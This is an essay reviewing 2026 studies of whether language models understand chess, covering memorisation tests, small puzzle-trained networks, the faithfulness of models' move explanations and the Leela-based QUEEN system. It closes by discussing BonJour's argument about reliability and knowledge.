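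*ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players. Ten models now rank above the stronger Maia-1900 on the leaderboard, though some of them have played only a few games.

A model that fails to give a valid action may still understand chess. For a similar reason, the current version of Epoch AI's chess-puzzle test prompts a model to continue if it stops before submitting a move.

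### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model could play well in ordinary games by remembering similar ones. Nobody outside the companies can check what their models read in training, so Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated how familiar positions were likely to be. They made three sets of 500:

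- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and did not occur in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and measured how many centipawns it lost compared with Stockfish's choice. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings:

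| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| Near | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

Some of Claude's failures were answers that ran into a length limit. Without those, 54.3% of its moves in random positions were illegal.

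Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them shouldn't break them more often in strange ones. The drop in move quality is harder to interpret, because the three sets of positions also differ in material and in how tactical they are. Even Leela's average loss, with two seconds of search, ranged from 4 centipawns in one set to 54 in another.

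The illegal moves may have another cause. A person normally looks at a board, but the models received a one-line code in which, for example, the number 8 stands for an empty row. A model could misread this unusual code and then apply the right rules to the wrong position. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other ways of presenting the position and had no human players for comparison.

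In one random position, White was in check. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 ignored the check and made a capture with a knight. With moderate reasoning, it got out of check, but with a capture that turned a good position into a lost one. This example is typical of the results. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77%, to 12 centipawns, in familiar positions and by 65%, to 299 centipawns, in random ones.

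Pleiss and colleagues take the smaller percentage as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorized. But the loss fell by about 550 centipawns in random positions and only 40 in familiar ones, so the absolute gains could support the opposite conclusion.

### A small network trained on puzzles

Some researchers have trained language models specifically on chess and credited them with understanding the game. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) compared such models with KinGPT, a small network of 25 million weights trained only on positions and their best moves. The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles with a checkmate in one, two or three moves.

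| Model | Training material | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles and writing about chess | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama, from which ChessGPT was made | General text | 1.2% | 19.3% |

ChessGPT has 3 billion weights, about 120 times as many as KinGPT. Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison shows that a model can do well on these puzzles without any wider ability, so a high score is poor evidence of understanding. But how ChessGPT finds its moves remains unknown from this comparison. KinGPT also had an advantage, because its training puzzles came from the same database as the test puzzles, with only the exact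 test positions removed.

The drop from 84.6% to 2.2% seems to show that puzzle skill depends on training with puzzles, but Beaver also had about 245 times fewer positions to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the type of positions. Tang also cautions that Beaver's failure doesn't directly count against another model trained on far more positions from games.

ChessGPT's developers reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt stated how good the position was. Tang found a rise of only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, the developers' figures were for checkmates in one move, while most of Tang's positions came from longer puzzles.

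Tang also gave RedPajama up to ten attempts per position. Stockfish rejected illegal and bad moves, and the program gave the model the reason for each rejection. With this feedback, RedPajama found the best move in 21.2% of positions, compared with 2.0% for ten attempts without it. The combined system plays better, but most of the added chess knowledge is in Stockfish.

### Do the stated reasons match the move?

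An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose its move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested faithfulness indirectly with 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it. Parfenova removed every direct mention of the move from the explanation, then gave the position and the edited explanation to a second model, which had to guess the move. If the explanation contained the real reasons for the move, it should have helped the second model guess correctly.

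When the second model was another copy of GPT-4.1-mini, it recovered the chosen move 38% to 40% of the time, but the correct move only 6% to 9%. The first figure may be high simply because the same model tends to choose the same move again. Two other models also received the position without an explanation, on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the second model received | Llama 3.3 recovered the move | Qwen3 recovered the move |
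|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and edited explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and unedited explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the useful information was in the name of the move, and the edited explanations made little difference. These rates are low partly because the two models often gave no readable move.

Explanations can still affect a model's choice. Parfenova had another model score every legal move, with and without an explanation taken from a different puzzle. Short explanations of this kind reduced how often the correct move ranked in the top three from 42% to 26%.

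The puzzles also show a model mentioning chess principles without applying them. In pawn endings, when GPT-4.1-mini's explanation mentioned a relevant idea such as the opposition or a passed pawn, the second model recovered the chosen move 54.8% of the time, compared with 25.9% otherwise. But the chosen move was right only slightly more often, 14.0% compared with 11.1%. In rook endings, moves explained with a relevant idea were right less often, 9.2% compared with 14.3%.

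Parfenova treats recovery of the move as a proxy for faithfulness, but this proxy can mislead in both directions. A player might truthfully say "I wanted a more active king" when three king moves fit that description, and an invented reason might point clearly to one move. The test shows that these explanations contain little specific support for the moves, but not what caused the choice. GPT-4.1-mini is also weak at chess, so a stronger model might give better reasons.

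### A system trained to play and explain

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to get strong moves and good explanations from the same system. Their program, QUEEN, connects a Leela network to a small language model through added layers that let the language model use Leela's activations. They first trained these layers on questions such as which pieces can give check, or what would be on a certain row after several moves.

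Next, they trained the system on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it in seven rounds. In each round, the system explained a position and suggested three moves, then explained the position after each move. Another language model combined these into a new explanation of the original position, with a reason for preferring one move. Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to discard cases where the new choice was worse, and trained the system on the rest. Like AlphaZero, it learned to produce directly what had earlier required looking ahead. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below that of the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess.

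Much of this ability depends on Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a separate version of QUEEN's language model without Leela, and it rated 514 when tested before the seven rounds, compared with 1782 for the normal version at that stage. It lost all 32 of its games, so the rating means little more than that it was too weak to measure. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) claims that QUEEN's language model rates only 514 without the engine, but that figure belongs to the separate version.

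QUEEN has to support each recommended move with a line of play. In 1,000 puzzles, its first move was free of serious mistakes 91.6% of the time, but the whole line was free of them only 68.8% of the time. So in about a quarter of the puzzles where the first move was sound, the line contained a serious mistake later on. The recommended move may still be good in those puzzles, but the line doesn't establish that it is.

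GPT-5.6 Sol also scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The concept score measures whether the text uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly and describes what the moves do. C1-4B is a small language model that other researchers trained to explain chess moves. The rating for Leela's network comes from Novaknown.

| System | Rating | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | 2987 | no text | no text |
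| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost every game) | 2.16 | 4.94 |

Sol gave its own explanations the highest marks for concepts and was judging a player much stronger than itself, so the exact scores may not be reliable. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN is weak here, and suggest that false descriptions can pass from one round of training to the next.

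Another possibility is that QUEEN copies Leela's move and then makes up a reason. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. So it doesn't always copy Leela, but it could still choose a move in its own way and invent the reason afterwards. A more direct test would be to change one line in QUEEN's written analysis, so that a good move appears to lose a piece, and see whether the final recommendation changes.

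### The silent engine and the fluent loser

Leela's network plays chess extremely well but gives no reasons for its moves, while C1-4B loses every game despite writing almost faultless English about chess. If knowing chess means knowing how to play it, Leela clearly knows it better.

C1-4B might still know some facts about chess, as a spectator can know the result of an ending without being able to win it. A language model that states the rule about the opposition correctly, in different wordings and without contradicting itself, has some claim to know the rule, but it can't recognise when the rule applies. A player who praises the opposition and then gives it away has learned to state the rule, and we would expect that player to fail to use it in a new position.

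### Must a player be able to give reasons?

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough for knowledge. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is only a hunch.

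Applied to a policy network, the argument runs:

1. To know that a move wins, a player must have grounds for thinking so.
2. Having grounds means being able to produce them when someone asks.
3. A policy network outputs a probability for the move and nothing else.
4. So a policy network doesn't know that the move wins.

Reliabilists reject the first premise because, they argue, small children and animals seem to know many things without being able to defend them. They can also explain why Norman's case seems odd, since nobody has good evidence that he is reliable, while people who know Leela's record have good evidence that its moves are strong. This evidence lets Leela's users learn from the network which move is good, but BonJour could still deny that the network knows it, because the network itself doesn't have the evidence.

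Another reply is that human experts would also fail to meet the standard in the second premise. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found that strong players quickly recognise meaningful groups of pieces, and that this recognition determines which moves they then analyse. This fits McDermott's remark that grandmasters are unaware of most of what happens in their brains.

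In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found direct evidence that chess players can misreport their own thinking. They gave strong players a position with a well-known checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the well-known mate said they were searching for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found.

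People also misreport the causes of their choices outside chess. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason.

The chess result is too narrow to support the reply, however. The players were wrong about how they were searching, but they had found a real mate and could have justified their choice by demonstrating it move by move.

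Reporting what caused a choice and justifying that choice are different abilities. A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and only later find a proof. The proof didn't cause the guess, but the mathematician now knows the theorem. In the same way, a reason that a player thinks of after choosing a move can still show that the move is good. So the evidence about human experts counts against requiring players to report what caused their choice, but not against requiring them to support it when challenged.

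GPT-4.1-mini rarely meets even this weaker requirement, since most of the moves its explanations supported in Parfenova's puzzles were wrong. QUEEN meets it when its supporting line is sound, whether or not that line produced the move. Leela's policy network can't meet it alone, but with tree search Leela can at least produce a line showing what would happen if it took a pawn it had left alone.
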